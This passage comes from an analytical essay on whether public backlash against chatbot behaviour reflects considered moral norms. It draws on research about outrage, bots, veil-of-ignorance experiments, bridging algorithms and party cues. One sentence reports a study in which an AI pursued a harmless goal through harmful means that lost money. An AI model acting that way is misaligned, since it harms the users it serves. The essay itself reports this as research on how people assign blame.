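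Readers seem to overestimate how many people are behind hostile posts. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) compared people's guesses with data from Reddit, where 3.1% of active accounts had posted a severely toxic comment over 18 months. Those accounts wrote a third of everything on the site, toxic or not. Americans guessed on average that about 41% of accounts had posted something severely toxic. They recognized toxic comments accurately, and in one survey they were nearly right about how much those accounts wrote, but they wrongly assumed that a lot of content must come from a lot of people. A looser definition of toxicity raises the true figure to 33%, so the size of the error depends on the definition, but people overestimated under every definition tested. An employee who reads 500 furious posts about a chatbot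 is likely to overestimate how many people wrote them if 20 people wrote half.

### How outrage grows online

The tone of posts is as unreliable as their number, because social media rewards people for sounding outraged. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, trained a program on 26,000 labeled tweets to recognize moral outrage. They then collected the tweet histories of 7,331 users, totaling 12.7 million tweets. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation, and the other half about a passenger dragged off a United Airlines plane.

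The researchers compared the likes and shares that each user's outraged tweets received on one day with how much outrage the user expressed the next. When likes and shares doubled, say from five to ten per tweet, outrage rose by 2 to 3%. The analysis controlled for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how outraged they had been in the past week. It was observational, but two experiments with 240 people on a simulated version of Twitter had results in the same direction.

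An increase of 2 or 3% is small, and it would be wrong to compound it daily, because the effect was weaker in people who had been tweeting for longer. Users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage is common, also responded less to likes, probably because they could see from their feeds how everyone else was writing. A newcomer to a forum full of angry complaints about a chatbot may likewise copy the tone of the other posts. The newcomer's complaint may be sincere, but a developer can't infer from its tone how strongly the person feels.

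Readers can also overestimate how outraged other people are. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues messaged people within 15 minutes of their posting a political tweet and asked how outraged they had felt while writing it. Other people then read the tweets and judged how outraged the writers were. In three studies, the readers' ratings were about 0.6 points higher than the writers' own on a seven-point scale. Readers did not overestimate happiness in the same way. Those who used social media more to follow politics overestimated outrage more, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2).

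These errors add up when people judge a crowd. In a further experiment, 600 people each saw one of two feeds of tweets. The tweets' authors had reported the same amount of outrage in both feeds, but one feed contained tweets whose outrage readers tended to overestimate. People who saw that feed thought the whole network was angrier. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that some observations in the first three studies had been duplicated by mistake, and got the same effects after correcting this. It is unclear whether authors who answer a researcher's message within minutes are calmer than those who don't, or whether they play down their anger when a stranger asks.

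### Fake accounts

Some of the apparent objectors in a backlash are not real people. On 19 August 2025 the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel introduced a plainer logo, and within hours X filled with complaints that the company had gone "woke". A week later, after its share price had slumped, the company restored the old logo and thanked its guests for "sharing your voices", as Bloomberg Law's *Cracker Barrel Scraps New Logo After Social Media Backlash* (2025) reported.

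PeakMetrics, which analyzes online conversations, examined 52,000 posts from the first day of the Cracker Barrel outrage and flagged 44.5% as likely automated. According to Gizmodo's *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say*, about 1,000 of the early posts called for a boycott, and PeakMetrics flagged 49% of those. Over the next two and a half weeks, as the number of posts passed two million, the flagged share was 24%. People running activist accounts started the complaint, and automated accounts then repeated it, some of them 10 to 20 times each.

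PeakMetrics sells this kind of monitoring, so it has a reason to find bots, and it can only infer automation from how an account behaves. One sign it used was identical wording, which appeared in 70% of the boycott posts. But people also paste slogans, and the company flagged only 49% of the boycott posts, so at least a fifth had copied wording but came from accounts that looked human. Even if every flag was correct, about 1.5 million posts remain that the company did not attribute to bots. The bots exaggerated the backlash, especially on the first day, but removing their posts doesn't show how many customers cared about the logo.

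Bots target more than consumer brands. In October, *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies* (Sarwar, 2026) reported on what researchers called the first documented case of large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation. In November, *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) reported that suspected bots produced nearly a third of the conspiratorial posts about recent outages. A company that invites public comments on its chatbot through an open web form should expect automated interference too. It is safer to draw a random sample from account records, and to reach people without accounts through a survey in which researchers select the respondents.

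The opposite mistake is to dismiss real objectors as bots. In August 2026, X announced that 200 accounts in a Chinese bot farm had been posting attacks on American data centers, which many Americans oppose. Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reports that Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, looked for the accounts and found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts whose posts nobody had liked, shared or answered. Bots are easy to find in a backlash, so a company that wants to discount the backlash also has to show that people saw the bots' posts and that the objection is much weaker without them.

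### The argument from differing stakes

Suppose a developer gets past all this and surveys real people. Agreement among them is evidence of a considered norm for the following reason:

1. Self-interest distorts people's judgments of what is fair.
2. Opposed interests distort those judgments in different directions.
3. Groups with opposed interests share this objection.
4. So self-interest probably doesn't explain it.

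There is good evidence that self-interest distorts judgments of fairness. In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of people identical papers from a lawsuit over a road accident. One person played the injured motorcyclist, the other played the driver, and they bargained over how much of $100,000 the driver should pay. Before bargaining, both privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. The people playing the motorcyclist guessed much higher. When people learned their roles before reading the papers, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterward. Knowing their side seems to have changed what people took from the evidence, not just how hard they bargained.

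*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested something similar with rules for an AI. The veil of ignorance is John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles for a society without knowing what position they will have in it. Across five studies, 2,508 people played a game in which four players each harvested trees from a field for a small bonus. Some fields had many trees and others few. Each participant chose a rule for an AI assistant, which would either help the players in the poorest fields or maximize the total harvest by helping those in the richest. Half of the participants knew their own field when they chose, and the rest learned it afterward.

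People who didn't know their field were more likely than those who did to choose the rule that helped the worst-off. Their odds of choosing it were between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high across the first four studies, and 2.6 times as high in the second, which had 890 participants. In the fifth study, the researchers removed the descriptions of the rules, called them "Principle A" and "Principle B", and left only bar charts of the results. They found no significant effect.

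The most useful result for a developer came after the game, when the researchers assigned everyone a new field for a hypothetical extra round and asked them to choose again. Some people who had chosen to help the worst-off, and had benefited from this, were now in a rich field where the same rule would leave them out. In the second study, 66% of those who had first chosen without knowing their field kept the rule, compared with 30% of those who had known it. Most people who had known that the rule would benefit them dropped it once it no longer did. The same could happen with complaints about AI. Illustrators who say that an image generator shouldn't copy living artists may hold that norm, or may only want the work back, and they would give the same survey answers either way.

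Not every choice made behind the veil lasted. Among people who first chose to maximize the harvest and were then moved to a poor field, only 29% of those who had chosen in ignorance stood by their choice, as did 33% of those who had chosen with full knowledge. Weidinger and colleagues think the veil works by making people think about fairness. In the first study, 51% of the variation in what people chose behind the veil was accounted for by whether they mentioned fairness when explaining their choice, and only 6.5% by their attitude to risk. But participants gave their explanations after choosing, and "fairness" is an easy way to justify having helped the worst-off. The stakes were also tiny. The maximum harvesting bonus was £1.50, and participants lost no money by standing by their choice in the hypothetical round.

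Outside the laboratory, self-interest is often weaker than these experiments suggest. The political psychologists David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed many surveys and concluded that it usually has little effect on opinions about public policy. The exceptions tend to be cases where the stake is large and obvious, such as smokers' views on cigarette taxes. This weakens the argument from agreement across groups. If heavy users of a chatbot hardly think about what they would lose, they would have agreed with everyone else anyway, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a considered norm. The evidence is strongest when the groups know what they stand to lose and still object.

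Whether agreement spans groups with different interests depends on which groups the developer asks. Frequent and occasional users of an image generator both benefit if it is cheap. They might agree that training it on artists' work without payment is fine, but because they share an interest, the developer learns little from their agreement until it also asks artists. Sometimes everyone a survey can reach shares an interest, and the people who would lose are children or live in a country where the company does no research.

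Agreement between groups with opposed stakes can rule out self-interest, but the groups may still agree because they all saw the same misleading screenshot or because they share a taste. Artists, programmers and retired teachers could all be annoyed by a chatbot that opens every reply with the user's name, but their shared annoyance would not be a norm. Researchers running the survey therefore have to correct respondents' mistakes of fact and then ask whether it is wrong for a chatbot to behave this way.

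### Grouping people by what they stand to lose

Most surveys about AI don't group people by stake. They report results by age, sex, party or country, because pollsters always record those groups.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) is a good example of what seeking agreement across groups can achieve. The researchers wanted rules for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars. For each topic, members of the public read about the issue, wrote what they thought the AI should do, and voted on one another's answers. The researchers ranked the answers by how much support each had in the demographic group that liked it least, and GPT-4 turned the highest-ranked ones into draft rules. Experts and a second group of the public revised the draft, and a third, larger group voted on the result. Each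 run took two weeks, cost about $10,000, and involved more than 1,500 people.

Overall support for the three sets of rules was 75 to 81%, and it was at least 70% in every group by age, gender, religion, race, education and party. That is impressive, particularly for vaccines, although the process had selected answers for this kind of agreement. But the results don't show what people with different stakes thought. Each party includes people who ask a chatbot about a lump because they can't afford a doctor, people with good insurance, and physicians. The first group has more to lose from a cautious rule than the second, and physicians have different interests again.

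Agreement between political parties or countries can hide disagreement between people with different stakes. Suppose that in each of two parties, 80% of people rarely use a chatbot and 20% rely on it every day. A proposed restriction has the support of 85% of the light users and 20% of the heavy users, whatever their party. Support in each party is then 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 20%, or 72%. A pollster could accurately report strong support in both parties, even though four out of five of the people the restriction would affect most oppose it.

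To group people by stake, a developer has to work out who gains and who loses from a particular change. For example, if people object that an image generator imitates living illustrators, the main groups might be these:

| Group | If the generator stops imitating living illustrators |
|---|---|
| Illustrators whose style it copies | Gain: less competition from cheap imitations |
| Heavy users, such as small publishers | Lose: have to pay for artwork or do without |
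| People who have never used it | Little change either way |
| The developer's staff and investors | Lose: fewer customers, at least at first |

If most small publishers agree with the illustrators that the imitation is wrong, they do so against their own interests, which makes their agreement the most valuable evidence in the survey. The illustrators' support for the change adds little, since they would probably support it whether or not they held a norm. For the same reason, it would be striking if they opposed it.

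The groups are rarely this tidy, since some illustrators use the generator themselves. A company can group people by what they do, using records of how often they use the product or questions about where their income comes from. It should ask about income after it asks about right and wrong, because the reverse order encourages people to answer as members of a trade. The company should also fix the groups before it sees any answers, because anyone free to redraw them afterward can usually find one grouping that makes an objection look universal and another that makes it look like a special interest.

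### Two ways to measure agreement across groups

Two existing systems already score statements by how well they do across groups rather than in total. One is Community Notes, the program on X in which volunteers write notes correcting misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Stefan Wojcik and colleagues described its method in 2022, when the program was called Birdwatch. The method assumes that each rating has four sources:

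predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating over all notes, and i_u is how generous user u is. The user's viewpoint is f_u, a number that may be positive or negative, and the note's slant is f_n. Their product is positive when the user and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The remaining term, i_n, is the part of a note's rating that neither generosity nor shared viewpoint explains, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note. In the original version, i_n had to reach 0.40.

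The program estimates all these numbers by fitting them to the ratings, so it infers viewpoints from how people rate, not from their stated politics. The fitting penalizes large values of i_n more heavily than large values of f_u and f_n, so when a shared viewpoint could explain a note's popularity, the program tends to attribute the popularity to that viewpoint rather than to a high i_n.

The other system is Polis, software for large public consultations. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes its use in vTaiwan, a Taiwanese consultation process that has involved over 200,000 people and contributed to 26 pieces of legislation. In December 2024, vTaiwan's organizers used Polis to discuss how Taiwan should regulate AI. Participants submit short statements and vote on other people's, and the software groups people who vote alike. For each statement,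 it calculates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies these shares. To stop very small groups from producing extreme values, Polis adds one to the number who agree and two to the number who voted, so a group of four who all agree counts as 5/6 rather than 1.

If you pick one person at random from each group, the product is the probability that they all agree.

Suppose a developer surveys 1,000 people about two complaints, with 800 people in group A and 200 in group B. Complaint one has the support of 95% of A and 20% of B, which is 760 plus 40 people, or 80% of the total. Complaint two has the support of 70% of A and 65% of B, which is 560 plus 130 people, or 69% of the total. Complaint one leads by 11 percentage points in the pooled totals. But multiplying the two groups' support rates puts complaint two ahead, with 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455 compared to 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 for complaint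 one.

A simplified version of the Community Notes formula gives the same ranking. In this version, an objection counts as 1 and no objection as 0, μ is 0.3, f_u is +1 for everyone in A and −1 for everyone in B, and differences in generosity and the penalties are ignored. For complaint one, 0.3 + i_n + f_n must equal 0.95 and 0.3 + i_n − f_n must equal 0.20, so i_n is 0.275 and f_n is 0.375. For complaint two, i_n is higher, at 0.375, and f_n is only 0.025. Membership of group A explains much of the support for complaint one but almost none for complaint two.

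| | Group A (800) | Group B (200) | Pooled | Product | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint one | 95% | 20% | 80% | 0.19 | 0.275 |
| Complaint two | 70% | 65% | 69% | 0.455 | 0.375 |

I simplified by setting the viewpoints by hand to match the groups, whereas both systems derive their groups from the votes. On X, the division that best explains how people rate is usually political, and in a Polis consultation it is whatever splits the participants most. Either division may be unrelated to who would gain or lose. A developer who wants to test for agreement across groups with differing stakes can use the same arithmetic but has to define the groups.

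The product also shrinks as groups are added. Three groups with 70% support each score 0.34, while two such groups score 0.49, although support is equally broad. And the product barely distinguishes 70% and 65% support from 90% and 50%, which gives 0.45, although half of one group disagrees in the second case. Reporting the lowest group's support alongside the product, as Konya and colleagues' ranking does, deals with both problems. It doesn't stop someone from lowering the product by splitting a hostile group in two. If group B became two groups of 100, each with 20% support, the product for complaint one would fall from 0.19 to 0.038 without anyone changing their mind.

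Small groups need larger samples than their share of the population would give them. With 200 respondents from group B, a figure of 65% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. If a random sample of the public included only 20 of them, the margin would be about 21 points, and the developer would learn very little about the group whose answer matters most.

### When the behavior harms only a few people

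The main objection to this marker is that it seems biased against minorities. Suppose a chatbot's habit seriously harms 50 people in every 1,000. 90% of them object, but only 30% of the other 950 do, because the habit has never caused them any trouble. Multiplying the two rates gives a score of 0.27. A complaint about an ugly menu that bothers 60% of each group scores 0.36, so a developer who ranked complaints by this score would fix the menu first.

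Giving every group equal weight is better than using the pooled total, in which the 50 would hardly count. But it gives the other 950 something close to a veto, and discussion may not help. Yang and Bachmann note that group deliberation often settles on compromises that neglect the needs of particular communities. Their remedy is to let people with similar votes talk among themselves before mixing the groups, as they did when 35 residents of the Swiss city of Winterthur met to divide an arts budget. People harmed by a chatbot could likewise work out their complaint together before anyone else judges it. But like-minded groups can talk themselves into more extreme positions, which is a reason to keep the mixed stage.

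A better fix is for the developer to describe to everyone else what happened to the people who were harmed and ask, "Is their complaint justified?" Asking "Do you object to this?" invites people to consult their own experience, and most of them have had no trouble. But someone who has never been lonely or deluded can still judge whether a chatbot should encourage a deluded person. If 75% of the unaffected say the complaint is justified, the product becomes 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675, and the complaint ranks well above the one about the menu. The decisive answers also now come from people with nothing to gain from the verdict, as Rawls wanted.

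One weakness of the repair is that many people will call almost any complaint justified if they lose nothing by agreeing. The wording can also influence their answers. In the fourth study by Weidinger and colleagues, participants knew that the other players were bots, yet those behind the veil were still more likely to choose the rule that helped "the players who are most disadvantaged". They are unlikely to have chosen it out of concern for the bots. A developer can check for these effects by including a complaint that deserves little support, such as one from a user who wants a chatbot never to disagree with anyone. If 70% call that justified as well, the developer can learn little from the 75%. The developer can also tell respondents what they would have to give up for a remedy.

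The people answering may also be less impartial than they look. Someone unharmed by a chatbot's flattery may enjoy it, and so have a reason to think the people it harmed should have been more careful. If almost everyone uses the product, there may be no large group without a stake. The developer could try to get around this with a veil of ignorance, asking people to choose a rule as if they might turn out to be any user, including one of the 50. But people in the experiments really didn't know which field they would get, whereas a confident, well-connected adult knows they are not an isolated teenager and can only pretend otherwise.

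Asking unaffected people whether a complaint is justified fails most seriously when they share a prejudice or can't imagine the harm. In 1961, Gallup found that most Americans who had heard of the Freedom Riders, who rode buses through the South to challenge segregation, disapproved of what they were doing. Some respondents may have accepted the complaint but disliked the method, which is another reason to ask about the complaint itself. But many white Americans did think the complaint was unjustified, and a survey would have recorded that view accurately. People may misjudge harms from AI for more innocent reasons. Someone who has never grown attached to a chatbot may find the attachment absurd and conclude that losing one couldn't badly hurt anybody.

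When the only people who object are those who say they were harmed, they may be pursuing their own interest, or nobody else may have understood what happened to them. A developer can't tell which is true by repeating the survey with a bigger sample. It has to check medical records, conversation logs and the accounts of the people affected to find out whether the harm is real, and then show what it learns to the people who said the complaint was unjustified.

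## Consistency with people's earlier stated principles

Comparing groups helps a developer find out whether people object only because they stand to gain. The developer can also check whether the objection follows from a general standard the objectors stated before anyone was arguing about the behavior.

A norm applies equally to cases that don't differ in any way that matters, so someone who thinks it is wrong for ChatGPT to flatter users should think the same of a similar chatbot. Suppose a user said in January 2025 that anyone who gives advice should be honest even when the truth is unwelcome, and in April objected to ChatGPT's flattery. The user can't have made up the January principle to justify the April complaint. A complaint made out of mere irritation might also match an earlier principle, but only by luck. So a match makes it more likely that the objection expresses a considered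 norm.

A backlash's consistency with a principle people stated earlier is stronger evidence of a considered norm when fewer possible complaints would fit that principle. Nearly everyone agrees that AI should be honest, including people who enjoy flattery, so almost any complaint about a chatbot's candor would fit that principle.

### The same person, not the same percentage

Comparing polls of different people doesn't show how many objectors are applying a principle they already held. Suppose 70% of the public say in one poll that chatbots should tell users unwelcome truths, and months later 70% of a new sample object to a flattering chatbot. As few as 40% of people may hold both views, because the 30% who rejected the principle could all be among the objectors. In that case, 43% of the objectors would be contradicting their earlier view.

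To rule this out, the company again needs a panel, as it did for persistence, so that it can link each person's verdict to the principle that person stated earlier. It also needs to compare objectors with people who don't object. If 95% of objectors had agreed that AI should be honest, but so had 95% of everyone else, the principle wouldn't explain the objection. The comparison would be more informative if 80% of objectors and 40% of the others had agreed that a chatbot should point out serious flaws in a plan even when the user only wants encouragement.

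### Matching principles to verdicts

A company could run the test as follows:

1. Find principles that individuals recorded before the disputed behavior was in the news.
2. Describe the behavior neutrally, without naming the company or mentioning the protest.
3. Give each person's principles to several raters who don't know about the dispute. Ask them whether the principles forbid the behavior, permit it or don't cover it.
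4. Ask the people who stated the principles whether the behavior is wrong, and compare their verdicts with what the raters inferred.
5. Pair each verdict with a randomly chosen other person's principles, to see how many matches chance alone would produce.

The raters must not know about the dispute, because general principles can be interpreted in many ways. A rater who knows that thousands of people are furious about flattery will probably read a sentence about respect as a ban on flattery. If the dispute is widely known, the company may have to recruit raters in a country where few people followed it.

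Suppose the raters find that 400 people's principles bear on the behavior, with 300 people's principles forbidding it and 100 people's permitting it. Of the 300, 210 say the behavior is wrong, and of the 100, 60 say it is acceptable, so 270 people (67.5%) give verdicts that match their principles. Since 250 of the 400 object, pairing principles with verdicts at random would produce matches about 56% of the time. The principles do predict people's verdicts, but only about 11 percentage points better than chance.

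### Changing one detail at a time

People can state a principle and still apply it only to companies or politicians they dislike. To detect this, researchers can keep the behavior the same and change who is responsible for it or who benefits. They might describe a chatbot that praises a reckless business plan, and randomly vary which company made the chatbot. They might also describe a chatbot that writes an admiring poem about one party's senator but declines to write one about the other party's, and vary which senator gets the poem.

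If each participant sees only one version, nobody can adjust one answer to fit the other, but the researchers can compare only groups. Suppose 70% of Republicans object when the chatbot snubs the Republican senator, and 25% object when it snubs the Democrat. At least 45% of Republicans must judge the snub differently depending on the senator's party, but the researchers can't tell which individuals do. To find out, they would have to show the same people both versions, preferably several weeks apart so that the comparison is less obvious.

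The third detail to change is whether a human or an AI did it. Would the same people object if a human business coach praised the reckless plan? This answer is harder to interpret than the answers for the other two details, because people and machines differ in ways that may be morally relevant.

### When the verdict comes first

Two lines of research suggest that asking objectors which principle their complaint rests on would produce nearly useless answers, though it would take much less work than checking the records.

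In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a magic trick to reverse the meaning of some of people's answers to a moral survey. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, such as whether protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The rest rated current issues that fell under such principles, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The survey was on a clipboard, and when participants turned back to the first page, a lightly glued slip of paper had come off and exposed reworded statements. Two of the statements they then read aloud and explained were the reverse of what they had rated, so someone who had wanted to forbid surveillance now appeared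 to want it permitted.

Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, even though the researchers counted anyone who later claimed to have felt that something was wrong as having noticed. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged the recorded explanations, and agreed that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing. Even when they had chosen the very end of the scale, they missed 31% of the reversals. Participants missed reversals of general principles about as often as reversals on concrete issues, although politically active people were better at spotting reversals on current issues.

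People may still have moral views. Participants who felt more strongly about a statement were more likely to catch its reversal. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar experiment in Argentina, where people were less confident about reversed answers even when they hadn't noticed the reversal, so some of the original opinion seems to survive. But a fluent justification is poor evidence of what someone believed ten minutes earlier, let alone before a backlash began. A single recorded rating is also weaker evidence than it may appear, so a company should ask about each principle at least twice, in opposite wordings, and exclude people who agree with both.

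The other line of research concerns party cues, or signals about where a political party stands. For *Party Over Policy*, Cohen (2003) recruited American students who had stated their politics and their views on welfare earlier in the term. In the first study, the students read a news report about either a generous welfare program, which paid a family with one child almost $800 a month plus many other benefits, or a harsh one, which paid $250 and few other benefits. The report also stated which party supported the program. Liberals' support averaged 5.46 out of 7 if Democrats were in favor and 3.15 if Democrats were opposed, and the program's generosity had no detectable direct effect. Conservatives followed Republicans just as closely. When a second study left out the parties, liberals preferred the generous program.

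The matching test would work well on these students because their earlier views were recorded. A liberal who favored welfare in September but endorsed the harsh program in November would fail it.

Comparing verdicts with earlier principles would have worked less well in the last of Cohen's four studies. Liberal students read a report about a job-training program and wrote an editorial for or against it. Without party information, 76% wrote in favor. When the report mentioned that Democrats opposed the program, 71% wrote against it. Students without party information appealed about equally to personal responsibility and to helping people in need, while those told of the Democrats' opposition put more weight on helping people in need. If a student had endorsed both values beforehand, a rater could have matched either verdict to one of them. Raters therefore need a fourth answer, "these principles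 conflict", and surveys of principles should include a question about which one takes priority.

The students who knew the parties' positions hadn't been lazy, since they remembered as many details as the others and listed as many thoughts. They also thought that party leaders had much less influence on them than on other Democrats, so objectors who sincerely deny following anyone may be wrong.

These were small studies of students, and the report always gave both parties' positions, so some students may have been reacting against the other side. Later work has found weaker effects in more realistic conditions. Rasmus Skytte measured the effect of party cues in real news coverage in 2025 and found that most people barely changed their policy views, according to PoliSciData's *Real News, Weak Party Cues*. Two large experiments in Tappin and McKay's *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive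 effort and policy information* (2026) found that giving people information about a policy made party cues less influential, but getting them to think harder did not. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* cautions that some people may use a policy's details to work out what their side would want.

AI companies should still worry about party cues, because people rely on them most when an issue is unfamiliar. In an experiment described by LSE (2019), Democrats accepted whichever position their party took on taxing sales or income, until they learned that sales taxes fall more heavily on the poor. According to a University at Buffalo blog post about a more recent experiment, cues on less visible issues could reverse which side most of a party's supporters took. Few people have a settled view on how a chatbot should answer questions about a senator. If a party leader condemns a chatbot on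 the first day of a backlash, the company should give survey respondents a full description of what the chatbot did and separately analyze the answers of those who haven't heard the condemnation.

### Whether people judge machines differently

Considerable evidence shows that people react differently to the same act when a machine does it, but researchers disagree about the direction of the difference. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies about hiring decisions that discriminated against women. One was based on a résumé-screening algorithm that Amazon developed and then scrapped. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less inclined to find the company legally liable. They also gave a company less credit when its algorithm reduced inequality. Bigman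 and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived motive, since people don't think of an algorithm as prejudiced against women.

In *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for three kinds of discrimination. They separately measured people's moral judgment ("cognition"), their emotions, and what they were inclined to do. Higher scores mean a stronger moral response.

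| Discrimination by | Cognition: AI / human | Emotion: AI / human | Behavior: AI / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 4.73 / 5.18 | 4.26 / 5.44 | 4.08 / 5.31 |
| Age | 4.78 / 5.22 | 4.44 / 5.39 | 4.18 / 5.28 |
| Gender | 4.53 / 5.14 | 4.02 / 5.13 | 3.75 / 4.86 |

The gap in cognition is about half as large as the gaps in emotion and behavior. If this holds more widely, people think discrimination by an AI is almost as wrong as discrimination by a person, but get less angry and do less about it. A developer who judged by how much people protest would then underestimate how many people hold the norm.

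Other studies point the opposite way. Across four studies with 1,252 people, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) found that people attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a human who did the same thing. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who gave an AI a harmless goal, which the AI pursued by harmful means that lost money. They blamed the AI more than the user. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no double standard, since people blamed whoever broke the norm, human or machine.

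How people assign blame seems to depend a great deal on the comparison they are making. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one experiment in which people blamed the automated half of a driving team less when both halves made a mistake, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more than human ones. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people held a human worker more responsible for a bad outcome when the worker's teammate was an AI rather than another human.

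So a developer can't apply a standard correction for how people treat machines. Nor is someone necessarily inconsistent if they judge a machine differently from a person. If their principle is that nobody should act out of prejudice, they can reasonably excuse a hiring algorithm that disadvantages women, because it has no motives. They can't excuse it if their principle is that women should have an equal chance of being hired. A person may also have a good reason to judge a machine *more* harshly. For example, a flattering chatbot can mislead millions of people, far more than a flattering friend would.

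Researchers can check whether the reason someone gives for a verdict is what led to it. Suppose a user says that flattery from a chatbot is worse than flattery from a friend because the company profits from it. Researchers can then ask about a human salesman who flatters customers to earn a commission. If the user objects to the salesman too, they are probably applying a principle about profit. If they find the salesman charming, something else must explain their objection to the chatbot, perhaps a dislike of chatbots.

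### What records of earlier principles exist

The matching test needs principles that are specific enough to rule something out, that people recorded before the dispute, and that researchers can link to individuals. Few existing records meet all three conditions.

National surveys have the longest history. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The answers help track the public mood, but they don't show which AI behavior people object to. A concerned person might object to a flattering chatbot, a blunt one, or both.

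In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a small experimental model on the result. Many of the principles were broad, for instance that the chatbot should give balanced and objective information. The list records the group's preferences rather than any individual member's views.

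The guidelines that Konya and colleagues developed in the same year covered narrower questions, such as what an AI should do when medical experts disagree about a vaccine. The answers show why relying on group totals is risky. An estimated 55% of the 273 participants agreed that the AI should admit there was no consensus and provide sources for every viewpoint, and an estimated 55% also agreed that it should "steer clear of the topic all together". If both estimates are right, at least 10% of the group accepted two incompatible rules.

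OpenAI collected far more detailed data for *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. An AI model also ranked the answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and lower on political and sexual content. But participants only ranked answers and never read the Spec, so the 80% doesn't show that they endorse its principles. OpenAI also acknowledges that participants judged each case without weighing one principle against another.

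A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published around 15,000 criteria that the participants had written or rated for individual prompts, which are closer to principles. For a prompt from an imaginary manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued, the criteria included stating a clear moral objection to discrimination and keeping a neutral tone that didn't scold. When the researchers scored new answers by the participants' criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

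That is a modest success, but the scores pool everyone's criteria, so they don't show whether individuals are consistent. People also wrote their criteria just after ranking the answers, so they may have been justifying the rankings they had just made. However, 685 of the original participants came back to rank new answers. Comparing each person's criteria with their later rankings would test individual consistency, though only on prompts they had seen before.

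These criteria are too specific to extend beyond cases like one manager's question, whereas the concern about AI measured in the national surveys is so general that it extends to every case. A principle such as "a chatbot should mention a serious risk even if the user hasn't asked" is at about the right level of generality. The best existing source of such principles may be the descriptions that people in Kirk and colleagues' panel wrote in 2023 of how they wanted AI to behave. They wrote them before the flattery of April 2025, and raters could still work out what the descriptions implied about it.

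A company that wants to use this marker in future should start recording users' principles now. It could ask a few thousand users each year to choose between conflicting principles, such as kindness and candor, and keep the answers until a dispute arises.

### When the principle is new

The test seems unfair to people who learn something from a new technology. For example, software can now clone a person's voice from a short recording, and many people think it is wrong to do this without permission. Hardly anybody would have listed this among their principles in 2010, because only a skilled mimic could do it then. Without an earlier principle to compare it to, a strict version of the test would rate their objection as less likely to be considered.

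Some objections to voice cloning follow from principles people already held. People already objected to fraud, which covers a scammer who clones a child's voice to demand money from a parent. In 1988 an American appeals court sided with the singer Bette Midler after Ford's advertising agency hired someone to imitate her voice in a commercial. But neither the objection to fraud nor the Midler ruling clearly covers a fan who clones a dead singer's voice, labels the recording honestly and gives it away. Someone who thinks this is wrong has arguably discovered that they care about people's control over their own voices, which they had no need to say before voices could be cloned.

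So raters should be free to answer that a person's principles don't cover the case, and the company should not count that answer as evidence either way. But anyone could then present a passing irritation as a newly discovered principle. To guard against this, the company can write down the new principle and see whether people apply it to later cases, including cases where they would rather not. For example, if a user objects to a company cloning an actor's voice, the test is whether they also object six months later when a comedian they like clones the voice of a politician they hate.

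### When consistency is dogma

Philip Converse's ideal citizen held perfectly coherent beliefs and could almost deduce their positions from them. Yankelovich objected that this described the neoconservatives, very bright people whose deductions, he thought, were leading the United States into a kind of disaster. Yet he also counted contradictions among the flaws of raw opinion. These views are compatible because people can remove contradictions either by thinking about hard cases or by refusing to look at them.

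Hall and colleagues suggest that perhaps only a rigid and legalistic mind can stick to its principles in every case, and that some of the flexibility they found may be openness to change. This interpretation is fair to people who knowingly make exceptions but generous to those who didn't notice they were contradicting themselves.

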